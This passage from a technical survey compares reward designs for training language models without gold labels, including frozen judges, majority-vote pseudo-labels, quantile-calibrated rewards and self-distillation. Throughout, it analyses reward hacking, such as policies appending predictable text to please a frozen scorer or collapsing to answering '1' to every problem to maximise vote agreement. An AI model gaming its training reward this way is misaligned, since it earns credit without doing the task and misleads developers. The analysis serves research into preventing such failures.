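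Wu and colleagues froze the copy to keep the penalty stable, save computation and prevent reward hacking. They justify this by reporting a small KL divergence between the trained policy and the frozen copy. A small divergence makes the policy less likely to write text very unlike the text the copy was trained on, but it doesn't show that the copy's predictions are still accurate. As earlier sections showed, a judge can lose its calibration after little drift, and a low average KL can hide a large change in behaviour. A more direct check would be to give the frozen copy the trained policy's reasoning and compare the copy's expected marks with the examiners' marks, separately for answers the policy grades well and answers it grades badly.

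### Comparing two situations

*Beyond State Consistency* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen model to train a world model, which predicts what an environment will show after an agent acts. One of the environments is WebShop, a simulated online shop. The frozen judge, Qwen3-8B, is a separate model, not an earlier copy of the one in training, but it raises the same question about fixed scorers.

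The data contain the real page that followed each action and the next action that an expert agent took. The judge computes the average log-probability per token of that recorded action twice, once given the real page and once given the predicted page. The Behaviour Consistency Reward, or BehR, is

R = −| ℓ(a* | predicted page) − ℓ(a* | real page) |

where a* is the recorded action and ℓ its average log-probability. The training code uses exp(R), which lies between 0 and 1. If the values are −0.2 for the real page and −2.5 for the predicted one, the reward is e^−2.3, or 0.10.

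This reward can detect an important omission even when most of the text is right. When Huang and colleagues removed irrelevant products from a page, BehR was 0.763. It was 0.100 when they removed the product the agent needed. A measure of word overlap gave 0.803 and 0.961 respectively, so it ranked the harmful change as the better prediction.

The absolute value also prevents the world model from increasing its reward by making the right action too obvious. In TextWorld, a text adventure game, a small agent appeared to succeed in the original simulation but failed in the real game on 42.5% of 200 tasks. Training with BehR cut these false successes to 9.5%.

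Huang and colleagues measured consistency in the shop on the tasks that an agent had solved in the real environment. They replayed the actions it had chosen in the simulation in the real environment and counted how many of these tasks it still solved. When the agent and the judge were both Qwen3-8B, the share rose from 34.5% to 48.3%, or from 10 to 14 of 29 tasks. With judges from two other model families, the share was 34.5% and 37.9%. However, an agent based on the larger Qwen3-32B did best with a judge from another family, at 57.6% compared with 48.5%. Each world model was trained only once, so the effect of the judge is hard to separate from chance.

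### What a fixed target closes

A fixed target removes the reward for confidence itself. A policy trained on self-certainty can always gain by sharpening its predictions, but BehR is highest when two probabilities match, and EDIT's penalty can't fall below zero. A solved problem added to the end of a response would earn nothing just for being predictable.

Averaging can still encourage padding, though on a smaller scale. In the grading example, suppose the policy adds four steps that restate its conclusion while the frozen copy's expected mark stays at 3. The total excess is still 1.5, but the code divides it by eight steps instead of four, which halves the penalty from 0.09 to 0.05. Padding lowers the penalty whenever the added steps exceed the tolerance by less, on average, than the steps before them. But padding can at most cancel the original penalty, whereas self-certainty has no upper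 limit.

BehR has a different gap, because the judge can give the recorded action the same probability on many different pages. Suppose that, on the real page, the judge gives the recorded click a probability of 0.4 and the "back" button 0.6. If the action is a single token, a predicted page earns the full reward even if the judge gives the click 0.4 and a wrong product 0.6. An agent that doesn't take the recorded action would behave quite differently in the simulation than on the real page.

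One method also needs examiners' marks and the other needs recordings of the real environment, while self-certainty needs neither. The target prevents some kinds of hacking because it uses evidence from outside the model, which freezing the judge does not supply.

Conditional Expectation Reward uses the current policy's probability of the gold answer, so the target is fixed but the scorer changes during training. An empty template should score low because it doesn't make the gold answer more likely. But the policy can raise its score by memorising that 17 × 24 is 408, even if its working doesn't improve. With a frozen scorer, memorising the answer would raise the score only if the policy wrote it in the response. Writing "the answer is 408" before any working might then be enough to score well, since the frozen model would give 408 a high probability whatever reasoning followed.

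## Rewarding agreement with the reference model's answers

A developer without gold answers can sample several answers to each question from a model, take the most common one as a pseudo-label, and reward the policy for matching it. The sampled answers can come from the policy in training, in which case the pseudo-label may change after any update, or from a frozen reference model, which keeps the label fixed throughout training.

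The method needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. A response that reaches the label through faulty reasoning still receives the full reward.

### How reliable is a vote?

Voting helps when a model's mistakes are scattered over many answers while its correct responses agree. Suppose there are K possible answers, and the model gives the correct one with a probability that exceeds that of any other answer by at least Δ. Vakada, Li and Ji (2026), in *Label-Free Steering*, show that a vote among G independent responses picks a wrong answer with probability at most

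(K − 1) exp( −GΔ²/2 )

To derive this bound, we pick one wrong answer and score each response +1 if it ends in that answer, −1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. The expected score is at most −Δ, and the wrong answer can win only if the average score over G responses is at least zero. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that an average of independent, bounded values is far from its expectation, and here it gives a probability of at most exp(−GΔ²/2). Summing over the K − 1 wrong answers gives the bound.

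With K = 4 answers and a margin of Δ = 0.4, the bound is about 0.23 for 32 responses and 0.02 for 64. The true risk can be much lower. If the four answers have probabilities of 0.55, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15, a vote among 32 responses goes wrong less than 1% of the time. With a margin of only Δ = 0.05, it takes about 3,300 responses to bring the bound down to 5%.

Vakada and colleagues checked the trend on 64 problems from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, using 64 responses per problem. Labels were more accurate when they were based on more responses and when the top answer had a larger lead over the second.

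If the model's most likely answer is wrong, Δ is negative and the bound does not apply. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this case for problems with two possible answers. If the model gives the correct answer 40% of the time, a majority vote among 33 responses is right about 12% of the time, and one among 101 responses about 2%. With more responses, the vote more reliably picks the model's most likely answer, which here is wrong.

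The votes don't reveal the error, because 90% agreement looks the same whether the answer is right or wrong. Wang and colleagues conclude that correcting such errors generally requires outside evidence.

### Changing labels and stored labels

Shafayat and colleagues tested what happens when the policy in training supplies the votes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, on DAPO, a set of 17,398 competition problems. At each step, the current policy wrote 32 responses to each of 16 problems, and those responses both determined the labels and served as training data.

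At first, accuracy on three held-out sets of competition problems rose about as fast as in training with gold answers. It peaked around steps 400 to 600, at roughly twice the starting accuracy, then fell sharply, while accuracy in training with gold answers kept improving. One pass through DAPO takes almost 1,100 steps, so the decline began before the policy had seen most of the problems.

As accuracy collapsed, the share of responses that agreed with the label jumped, so the reward did not reveal the collapse. The KL divergence from the base model jumped too. By step 1,200, the policy was writing a few incoherent tokens followed by the answer 1, whatever the problem. One complete response was the word "espionage" and the answer 1. If a policy always answers 1, its answers all agree, so it gets the maximum reward, as would a policy that solved every problem.

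The training included a KL penalty with a coefficient of only 0.001, so a response would need to drift by 1,000 nats before the penalty cancelled a reward of 1.

Training with labels stored from the base model was much more stable than training with changing labels, and it reached comparable performance. Shafayat and colleagues report this comparison only for this model, in a plot without exact figures.

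Storing the labels removes the reward for the template. If the stored label is 1 for 3% of the problems, a policy that always answers 1 earns an average reward of 0.03, and any policy that seriously attempts the problems should earn more. With changing labels, the policy earns 1 on every problem as soon as it uses the template consistently.

Harder problems seem to make the template more likely. Training on MATH, an easier set, also led to a collapse, but only after more than two passes. When Shafayat and colleagues kept only the easiest third of DAPO, accuracy did not collapse in three passes and roughly matched that of training with gold answers on the full set. They chose the easy problems either by how often the base model matched the gold answers or by how often its responses agreed with each other, and both methods worked. The second method needs no gold answers, so a reference model's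 votes can help select problems as well as label them.

A likely reason is that votes on hard problems are split among many answers. If the leading answer appears in only 4 of 32 responses, a common guess such as 1 can win by chance. Rewarding that guess makes it more likely on other hard problems too, where it may win more votes.

### What repeated votes do to one problem

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, used the formula for the KL-regularised optimum to calculate the effect of a majority-vote reward. If the policy gives the majority answer with probability p, an exact update changes this to p*, where

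p* / (1 − p*) = e^(1/β) · p / (1 − p)

The update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), whether or not that answer is correct. With β = 1, one exact update raises a probability of 40% to 64%, a second raises it to 83%, and a third to 93%.

These repeated gains assume that the penalty at each update applies to drift from the previous policy. If it always applies to drift from the original frozen model and the label doesn't change, the optimum stays at 64% however long training lasts. He et al. used no penalty in their default setting, so the probability had no such limit there.

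Theorem 1 in their paper assumes that the majority answer to each problem never changes and that every update makes that answer more likely. Under these assumptions, the policy's probability of giving that answer converges to 1 at a geometric rate. In the limit, the policy gives only that answer, and responses that reach it keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference model.

The proof needs a stronger version of the second assumption. A probability that rises from 40% to 45%, then to 47.5%, with each step half the size of the last, increases at every update but never passes 50%. The proof therefore assumes that each update covers at least a fixed share of the distance to the exact optimum. If that share is 10% and β = 1, the gap between the probability and 1 eventually halves about every 11 updates.

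He et al. tested both assumptions by training separately on each of four problems for 50 steps, with 1,024 responses per step. The majority answer never changed, and its share of responses grew from between 7% and 15% to about 99%.

### Why the template needs a moving majority

He and colleagues present this sharpening as the mechanism behind collapse, but the theorem can't explain the template. If the majority answer to each problem never changed, labels from the current policy would always match labels stored at the start, and the two versions of Shafayat and colleagues' experiment should have behaved alike, apart from sampling noise in the votes. The theorem also predicts that the policy will settle on the answer that led at the start for each problem. For the policy to answer 1 everywhere, the majority must have changed on nearly every problem whose original majority answer wasn't 1.

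The text of the responses also contradicts the prediction. Under the theorem, a response that ends in the majority answer should resemble one the reference model might have written, but a base model trained on mathematics would rarely write "espionage" as its whole solution.

The test on four problems could not detect this kind of failure, because He and colleagues trained on each problem separately, so an update for one problem could not change the vote on another. The test also used far more responses per problem than the eight they normally sample. On one of the problems, the leading answer began with 12.7% of the responses. Eight responses are too few to identify such a leader reliably, so the label could easily change from one step to the next.

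The theorem therefore describes training better when the labels are stored, because the majority answer can't change. When the labels can change, the theorem applies to the growth of confidence on a problem only while the majority answer stays the same.

A model can start giving a template answer to a small group of questions while its overall accuracy improves. Vakada and colleagues used votes to train a model that reads images, and its accuracy on MathVista, a test of visual mathematics, rose from 61.6% to 65.4%. But the trained model answered 0 to all 49 questions about the age gap between people. This barely affected the overall score, so the researchers found it only by inspecting individual answers.

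### How soon training collapses

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with changing labels and varied the temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of responses per problem. Nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. When they combined the most stable choices, training still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. A KL penalty with β = 0.005 delayed the decline by only about 40 steps.

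Training collapsed sooner when each vote used more responses. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 responses and within 220 with 16, but remained stable for a full pass with eight or fewer. More responses should give more reliable labels, so random errors in the vote can't be the main cause of the collapses. He and colleagues suggest that larger votes strengthen the majority signal, but their formula for an exact update does not contain the number of responses.

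Wang and colleagues compared several rewards across five models and six benchmarks, training each model on the test questions without their answers. Training collapsed in 3 of the 30 model-benchmark combinations with majority voting and in 11 with a reward for low entropy, another way to reward confidence. Majority voting also did serious damage in some runs they did not count as collapsed. One 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 22.0% to 33.6% on a set of competition problems but fell from 39.5% to 10.9% on a larger set of mathematics questions.

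Small training sets are often safer. He et al. trained for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while runs with 512 or more collapsed. By the end of training, the KL divergence from the reference model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512, so the stable and collapsed runs differed only modestly in average drift.

Shafayat and colleagues give a plausible explanation. With only a few problems, the policy soon settles on one answer to each. All responses to a problem then earn the same reward, and learning stops. A large set keeps supplying problems on which the responses disagree, so the policy can still gain reward by giving the same answer to every problem.

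A small set does not guarantee stability, though. In Wang and colleagues' tests, voting collapsed on the 30 problems of AIME 2025 for two models that started with accuracies of 0.8% and 0.3%.

### Amplifying answers, right or wrong

He and colleagues also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, to see whether rewards of this kind correct mistakes or only reinforce existing answers. The reward in this experiment was the average log-probability the policy gave to its own response, not a vote. After 100 passes, the answer the model produced when it always chose the most likely next token had changed from wrong to right on only two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model mostly became more certain of the answer it already had.

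Training on one problem can still help with another. The researchers took six problems on which the highest-reward response was usually wrong and trained on each separately. Each time, the model learned to solve the same two other problems, which it had previously got wrong. It had also learned to solve these two in the first experiment, so it was already easy to get the model to answer them correctly, and the result doesn't show that such transfer is common.

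How long a model trains before it collapses may also tell us something about the model. He et al. define the Model Collapse Step as the training step at which "reward accuracy" falls below 1%. Reward accuracy is the share of responses that get the same reward from the vote as they would from the gold answer. When responses follow a template, the vote rewards all of them and the gold answer would reward almost none, so reward accuracy falls close to zero.

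Across seven models from three families, those that collapsed later tended to gain more from ordinary training with gold answers. The models collapsed between steps 14 and 195, and finding the collapse point for all seven used 5.6 times fewer tokens than training them all with gold answers. A developer could therefore use short runs to choose a base model.

He and colleagues state that the measure requires no gold answers. Training uses none, but they define the measure using reward accuracy, and calculating that requires the gold reward for every response. A developer without gold answers could instead watch for one answer spreading across unrelated problems. With seven models from three families, it is also hard to distinguish a general relationship from differences between the families. In other runs, smaller models collapsed later than larger ones from the same family, so a late collapse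 does not simply mean that a model knows more.

### Frozen labels and frozen scores

Freezing the judge seems to have opposite effects in two experiments. It stabilised training on majority votes, but in INTUITOR's comparison run, the policy exploited only the frozen version of the confidence scorer. The results differ because the policy can raise a frozen scorer's score by adding text, but it can't change a stored label, which a program compares only with the final answer.

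Adding an extra solved problem to the end of the response raised the frozen confidence score, but it would not help here. If the program reads the last answer, the extra problem's answer replaces the original one and probably loses the reward. If it reads the first, the extra text has no effect. A policy might still gain by listing several answers if the program accepts any of them, but a developer can fix that by requiring exactly one.

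| Signal | Judge | Way to earn reward without being right | Result in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | Frozen | Add predictable text | Exploited near update 100 |
| Self-certainty | Updated | Write predictable text or become more certain | Stable in short runs, collapsed in longer ones |
| Majority vote | Updated | Give the same answer to every problem | Accuracy peaked, then collapsed |
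| Majority vote | Frozen | Repeat a wrong stored label | Stable |

He and colleagues found that freezing the labels did not prevent the policy from collapsing, which qualifies the last row. They sampled eight responses to each of 1,024 problems, took the labels from these responses, and then made 1,024 updates without sampling again. The majority-vote reward reached 1.0, while accuracy on all three held-out test sets fell to zero.

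He et al. take this as confirmation that training can reach the optimum in their formula, but that is doubtful because the formula applies to each training problem separately and doesn't imply that accuracy on other problems should fall to zero. They define the majority-vote reward as agreement among the current policy's responses, so a template answer repeated across those responses would also score 1.0, even if it matched few of the stored labels.

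Old responses may have done more damage than frozen labels. By the last update, the policy was learning from text written by a version of itself from more than 1,000 updates earlier. In a separate run with changing labels, He and colleagues made 64 small updates from each batch of responses, and training collapsed within 20 steps, or about 1,280 updates. When they made one update per batch, training stayed stable for the whole pass. They did not repeat the frozen-label run with gold answers, which would have shown whether the labels mattered. Shafayat and colleagues, by contrast, used stored labels to judge responses that the policy kept generating during training.

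### The cost of a wrong label

A stored label protects against the template because the policy can't change it, but this also means the policy can't correct a label that is wrong. Suppose the label is wrong and three of the policy's eight responses to the problem are right, while the other five match the label. The five wrong responses each get an advantage of 0.77 and the three right ones −1.29, so the update makes the correct answer less likely. The mistake is rewarded whenever the policy makes it, even after the policy improves. If seven of the eight responses are right, the one that still matches the label gets an advantage of 2.65.

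With changing labels, the vote would switch to the correct answer once most responses were right. Vakada and colleagues' results suggest that this happens. On MATH-500, a vote among the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses was right 65.5% of the time. After all of the model's weights were trained on changing votes for the same 500 problems, a single response was right 83.8% of the time. If the labels had stayed fixed at the untrained model's votes, a policy that matched them all would have scored only 65.5%. Part of the gain may come from the model giving its final answers in a readable form, which explained some of the improvement on one of the image tests.

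Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that during training their policy learned to solve most of the competition problems on which the initial vote had been right, and occasionally solved others. A majority vote that is updated during training can therefore shift towards the correct answer or towards a template, and freezing the labels prevents both.

Gold answers still worked better than changing votes in Vakada and colleagues' full-weight runs. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 85.1% with gold answers, only slightly more than with votes. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B reached 87.9% with gold answers and 77.0% with votes. Some of the advantage may come from memorising the gold answers, since the training and test problems were the same.

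Wrong labels may do little harm outside the problems they belong to. He et al. selected 32 problems on which nearly every initial majority answer was wrong, even though more than 40% of responses agreed on it. After 100 training steps, none of the labels was correct, but accuracy on two separate sets of competition problems had still improved. With only 32 problems, the result doesn't show what thousands of wrong labels would do.

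### Between frozen and changing labels

Some methods let the labels change, but more slowly. Co-Reward adds a vote on a rephrased version of each question. This can expose answers that depend on the wording, but it doesn't catch a policy that answers 1 to every question. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, Co-Reward collapsed in 3 of the 30 combinations, as often as ordinary voting. A later version, Co-rewarding, can instead take its labels from a lagged copy of the policy.

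Suppose each update sets the lagged copy's weights to 99% of their old values plus 1% of the policy's. After a lasting change in the policy's weights, the copy needs 69 updates to move halfway to the new values. A policy that suddenly adopted a template would receive little reward during that time, because the copy would still vote for other answers. The copy could also pick up real improvements from the policy and correct some of its labels. But it protects less against a slow shift. If an answer gradually becomes more common across many problems, the copy will give it more often too, and its votes may begin to reward the template.

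Wang and colleagues store the policy's responses to a problem the first time they all agree. If a later vote favours a different answer, the method discards the new label and trains the policy to reproduce the stored responses. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, accuracy was 58.4% with this rule and 56.3% without it. The rule relies on an early unanimous answer being more trustworthy than a later majority, so it also preserves any mistake on which all the responses once agreed.

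## Measuring rewards against the reference model's own results

Stored responses from a reference model can provide a scale for rewards, in addition to supplying labels. The quantile reward from the first section replaces a raw reward with the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher. Researchers also call this reward calibration, which is different from making a model's confidence match its accuracy.

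The same raw reward can be good on one prompt and poor on another, and the spread of rewards differs between prompts. Suppose the reference model's responses to a request for a limerick score between 0.1 and 0.3, and its answers to a factual question score between 0.6 and 0.9. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the best limerick against the worst by e², or about 7, and the odds of the best answer against the worst by e³, or about 20. Calibration puts the rewards for every prompt on the same scale from 0 to 1.

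In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) used a reward model trained on human preferences about helpfulness to score 100 responses from the reference model to each of 10 prompts. On most prompts, the scores differed considerably from the responses' ranks, and the size of the difference varied between prompts.

Calibration preserves the order of the raw rewards, so it can't correct a reward model that ranks a bad response above a good one. It also discards the size of the differences. If three reference responses score 0.50, 0.51 and 0.99, the two gaps become equal.

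The treatment of ties matters when a program scores every response as either 0 or 1. Suppose a tie counts as a full win and the reference model solves a problem 5% of the time. A wrong answer then gets a reward of 0.95, because it ties with 95% of the reference model's responses, and a right answer gets 1. Solving this hard problem therefore adds only 0.05 to the reward. Balashankar and colleagues count a tie as half a win, so the wrong answer gets 0.475 and the right one 0.975. The difference is then 0.5 whatever the pass rate.

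### Uniform for the reference model only

When there are no ties, a reference response's calibrated reward is at most 0.3 exactly when its raw reward is among the lowest 30% of the reference model's rewards. This happens 30% of the time, and the same argument works for every other threshold between 0 and 1. The reference model's calibrated rewards are therefore uniform on [0,1], whatever the prompt or the reward model.

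The policy's calibrated rewards are not uniform once training has changed it. If q is the calibrated reward, the formula for the optimal policy gives q the density

e^{q/β} / ( β (e^{1/β} − 1) )

With β = 0.1, 63% of the optimal policy's responses score above 0.9, compared with 10% of the reference model's. The policy's average score is 0.90. This is also its win rate, the probability that the reward model scores one of the policy's responses above a random response from the reference model.

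The density never rises much above 1/β, so at β = 0.1 the optimal policy makes no response more than about ten times as likely as the reference model does. With raw rewards, one response with an extreme score could take nearly all the probability. The cap can allow the policy to meet the condition for the correlation-based guarantee described earlier. The optimal policy's chi-squared divergence is about 1/(2β) − 1, or 4 at β = 0.1. If the calibrated reward has a correlation of 0.8 with the true reward, the guarantee requires a gain of more than 1.2 standard deviations in calibrated reward, and the optimal policy gains 1.39. At β = 0.01, the guarantee requires a gain of more than 4.2, but the policy gains only 1.70. Balashankar and colleagues report that calibration reduced reward hacking, but this calculation suggests that the protection depends on keeping β fairly large.

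### Quantile Reward Policy Optimization

Knowing how the rewards are distributed also solves a computational problem. Rearranging the formula for the optimal policy gives

β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) = r(x,y) − β log Z(x)

If Z(x) were known, a developer could train the policy by regression, adjusting it until the left side matched the right for each scored response. But Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and similar methods avoid calculating it by comparing two responses to the same prompt. This cancels Z(x), but the policy can then learn only from the difference between the two responses.

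Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO), the method of Matrenok and colleagues, relies on the fact that Z(x) is the average of e^{r/β} over the reference model's responses. It therefore depends only on the distribution of their rewards. For calibrated rewards, which are uniform, it is

Z = ∫₀¹ e^{q/β} dq = β (e^{1/β} − 1)

With β = 0.1, β log Z is 0.77 for every prompt. Training therefore makes responses above the 77th percentile more likely than they were under the reference model, and the rest less likely. A response with a quantile reward of 0.75 should become about 18% less likely, although it matches or beats three quarters of the reference responses. Estimating Z from raw rewards would be infeasible because rare, very high rewards dominate the average. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that it would take about 10⁴⁰ samples at this β if the rewards were normally distributed.

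Before training, the reference model writes between 1 and 20 responses to each prompt, and the reward model scores them. QRPO uses these stored rewards to estimate the quantile of each training response, which can come from the reference model, another model or an existing dataset. Even a single stored reward gives an estimate that is right on average, though each estimate can only be 0 or 1. With ten stored rewards and a true quantile of 0.7, the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.14. At β = 0.1, an error of that size changes the target probability by a factor of about 4.

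Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with three methods that learn from pairs of responses, training 225 models with each method. The table shows length-adjusted win rates, in per cent, on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic test of chat responses.

| Model and training data | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 47.7 | 49.2 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 39.4 | 47.0 | 39.5 | 49.8 |
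| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 42.1 | 44.0 | 40.7 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8 | 38.8 | 31.5 | 38.8 |

On programming problems, where the reward was the share of tests passed, QRPO raised the average from 20.9% to 32.7%, compared with 30.2% for DPO. The researchers did not compare it with GRPO.

These results are weaker evidence for the quantile scale itself. The best chat results came with β = 0.0003, which puts the threshold at 0.998. The selected models used only one or three stored rewards per prompt, so training could raise a response's probability only if its reward matched or beat all of them. Most updates lowered probabilities, and any improvement depended on the lost probability moving to better responses. Matrenok and colleagues saw models trained with small β improve quickly and then deteriorate sharply.

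*InfAlign* uses the same scale to train a policy for best-of-n sampling, in which developers sample several responses and keep the best, as they often do in practice. For the best of four, Balashankar and colleagues replaced the calibrated reward q with e^{10q}, which gives more weight to the highest quantiles. This raised the best-of-four win rate by up to 3% on helpfulness and 8% on summarisation over the best competing method, as judged by a larger reward model that agreed with human preferences only about 77% of the time. The researchers stored 100 reference responses per prompt, enough to keep every estimated quantile within 0.14 of its true value with 95% probability. Halving that error would take four times as many responses.

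### When the policy beats every stored response

With ten stored responses, the quantile moves in steps of 0.1. If the best of them scores 0.80 and the policy writes four responses that score 0.82, 0.88, 0.93 and 0.99, all four get a quantile reward of 1. GRPO would then give each an advantage of zero, and QRPO would give each the same target, so the policy can't learn from the differences between their scores.

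This saturation doesn't require much drift. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference model is only 1.3, but about 49% of its responses would beat all ten stored ones, compared with 9% of new responses from the reference model.

At this level of drift, much of the problem is that there are too few stored responses. A response better than 95% of the reference model's beats all ten stored responses 60% of the time, and one better than 99.9% does so 99% of the time, so the two often tie. With 1,000 stored responses, their estimated quantiles would usually be close to 0.95 and 0.999, which would separate them again.

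More samples from the same reference model stop helping once the policy is far ahead. If one response is better than all but one in a million reference responses, and another is better than all but one in a billion, even their exact quantiles differ by less than 0.000001. QRPO lets a developer stretch the scale, for example by converting quantiles to values of a standard normal distribution, which would give these two responses 4.8 and 6.0. But estimating such quantiles would take an enormous number of stored responses, and any response that beat them all would get an infinite reward.

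Matrenok and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but did not test it directly. Their closest evidence comes from varying the number of stored rewards. More stored rewards steadily improved the result when the reference model wrote the training responses, but one or three were nearly enough when a stronger model wrote them, because most of those responses scored near or above the highest stored reward.

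They propose replacing the reference model with a newer copy. The copy's own quantile rewards are uniform again, so the scale can separate the policy's responses. But if the copy also replaces the old reference in the log-ratio, the policy can drift further. Each round at β = 0.1 can make a response about ten times as likely, so two rounds can make it a hundred times as likely. Halving β instead and keeping the old scale would allow a factor of only about 20.

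### Pass rates and the value of a prompt

With right-or-wrong rewards, a developer can keep the raw reward and estimate Z(x) separately for each prompt, because the only unknown is the reference model's pass rate, p_ref. Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, do this in a method called A*-PO. They use β log Z(x), which they call the optimal value V*. It is the highest reward, after subtracting the KL penalty, that any policy can achieve on the prompt:

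V*(x) = β log( 1 + p_ref (e^{1/β} − 1) )

With β = 0.5, V* is 0.14 for a pass rate of 5% and 0.72 for a pass rate of 50%. During training, the policy generates one response per prompt, and the update moves β times the response's log-ratio towards the reward minus V*.

Brantley and colleagues estimate V* from eight reference responses. If the reference model's pass rate on a problem is 5%, all eight are wrong 66% of the time, and the estimate is then 0. One success would give 0.29. An optional step in their algorithm removes every prompt whose stored responses are all wrong, so in those cases it would discard this problem even though the reference model can sometimes solve it. A developer would need 59 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

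Keeping the prompt makes the error much less harmful. When the policy generates its own training responses, subtracting the same number from the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the average update, because the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over the policy's outputs. A poor estimate of V* therefore only makes the updates noisier. This doesn't hold for regression on stored responses, where an error in Z would systematically shift the regression targets.

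The choice of β also affects the noise. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026), which estimates V* from a lagged copy of the policy, points out that the estimate approaches the best sampled reward when β is small and the average when β is large. At β = 0.001, a prompt with a 5% pass rate has a V* of 0.997, but if all eight samples fail, the estimate is still 0. Brantley and colleagues therefore use β = 0.5 for the estimate and 0.001 for training. Because of this mismatch, the policy can't reach the regression targets exactly.

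On MATH-500, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with A*-PO reached 76.2% after 11 hours, including the time to sample the reference responses. GRPO reached 73.2% in 20 hours, and its KL divergence from the reference model was 0.172, compared with 0.078 for A*-PO. With smaller models, the two methods were about equally accurate. GRPO used only two responses per prompt in these tests, so it had nothing to learn from when both were right or both were wrong.

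### Using pass rates to direct training

Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, use stored pass rates to decide how strongly to train on each prompt. Sharpening means that training concentrates probability on solutions the model already finds easily. Single attempts improve, but the model may solve fewer problems when it can try many times. One remedy is to maximise the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The researchers prove that, with a KL penalty, this has the same optimal policy as ordinary training in which the reward for a correct answer is multiplied by

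k (1 − p*)^{k−1}

Here p* is the optimal policy's pass rate, which they calculate from p_ref, k and β. With k = 4 and β = 0.1, the multiplier is 0.46 for a problem the reference model solves 1% of the time and 0.09 for one it solves half the time, so harder problems get more weight. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would cancel the multiplier, so they apply it after that division.

Storing 30 responses per prompt for the MATH training set took half an hour, compared with 10 to 12 hours for a training run. On AIME 2026 competition problems, models trained with k above 1 usually gained less on single attempts but did better when allowed many attempts. On the hardest MATH problems, the method matched an existing one that needs at least k new responses per prompt at every step.

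The stored estimate is least reliable on the hard problems that the method is meant to favour. At a pass rate of 1%, there is a 74% chance that all 30 responses are wrong. If they are, the calculation sets p* to zero and the multiplier to 4, which is more than eight times its correct value. The multiplier stays at 4 even if the policy later solves the problem reliably. A single success among the 30 would give a multiplier of 0.36. The researchers conclude that extra samples are most valuable on such problems. About 300 samples would give a 95% chance of at least one success.

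Policy drift can make decisions based on the reference model's pass rate out of date, even though p_ref and V* still describe the reference model correctly. Suppose the reference model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts. Neither 30 nor 300 samples are likely to contain a success, so dropping the problem before training would be reasonable. If training on related problems then raises the policy's pass rate to 50%, the problem becomes useful. More samples from the reference model would not reveal this, but eight new responses from the policy would include at least one success 99.6% of the time.

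## Using the reference model as a token-by-token teacher

A quantile or a pass rate helps set one reward for a whole response. If a 500-token response ends in a wrong answer, that reward doesn't show where the mistake occurred. On-policy self-distillation, introduced in the first section, gives the policy a target at every token. The extra information in the teacher's prompt can be a worked solution, an expert's demonstration or feedback on an earlier attempt.

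With KL as the divergence, the loss at each position of the policy's response is KL(p_T ‖ p_S), where p_T is the teacher's next-token distribution and p_S is the policy's. The gradient updates only the policy. Because the policy isn't given the extra information, it has to learn to match the teacher's predictions from the problem alone.

Suppose the policy has written "340 +" in the multiplication problem. It assigns a probability of 0.30 to "68", 0.60 to "58" and 0.10 to a third token. The teacher, which has a worked solution in its prompt, assigns them 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02. The loss at this position is 0.97. Its gradient pushes each of the policy's logits in proportion to the teacher's probability minus the policy's, which is +0.65 for "68" and −0.57 for "58".

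This push is the same whichever token the policy writes next, but the pushes at later positions depend on that token. If the policy writes "58", the teacher has to predict what follows "340 + 58 =". It could predict 398, which is the correct sum, or 408, which is the value in the solution in its prompt, or it could stop to fix the mistake, as a careful solver would. The loss trains the policy towards whichever of these the teacher predicts.

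The method can work well when the extra information is easy to use. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on requests that required the right call to a software tool. The model solved 42% of them unaided and all of them with a demonstration in its prompt. After self-distillation, it solved 70.6% of new requests without a demonstration, compared with 63.2% after supervised fine-tuning on the same demonstrations. Its average on six general tests stayed almost unchanged at 65.4% after self-distillation but fell to 56.0% after fine-tuning. On chemistry questions, however, a 3-billion-parameter model learned less from self-distillation than from fine-tuning. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to its weaker ability to learn from examples in a prompt.

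The teacher got its perfect score on responses it wrote itself. During training it has to predict the next token of text the policy wrote, where it may be much less accurate.

### Predicting the gold solution from the policy's text

*Adaptive Supervised Anchoring for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a frozen teacher's top prediction matches the next token of the gold solution when that solution is in its prompt. The test used 200 problems from SimpleMath, a set of decimal arithmetic exercises whose gold solutions follow a fixed template and give the answer to four decimal places. When the prefix also came from the gold solution, the match rate was 78.0% for Qwen3-1.7B and 80.4% for Qwen3-4B. When the prefix came from the policy's own response, the rate fell to 3.0% and 6.5%, respectively.

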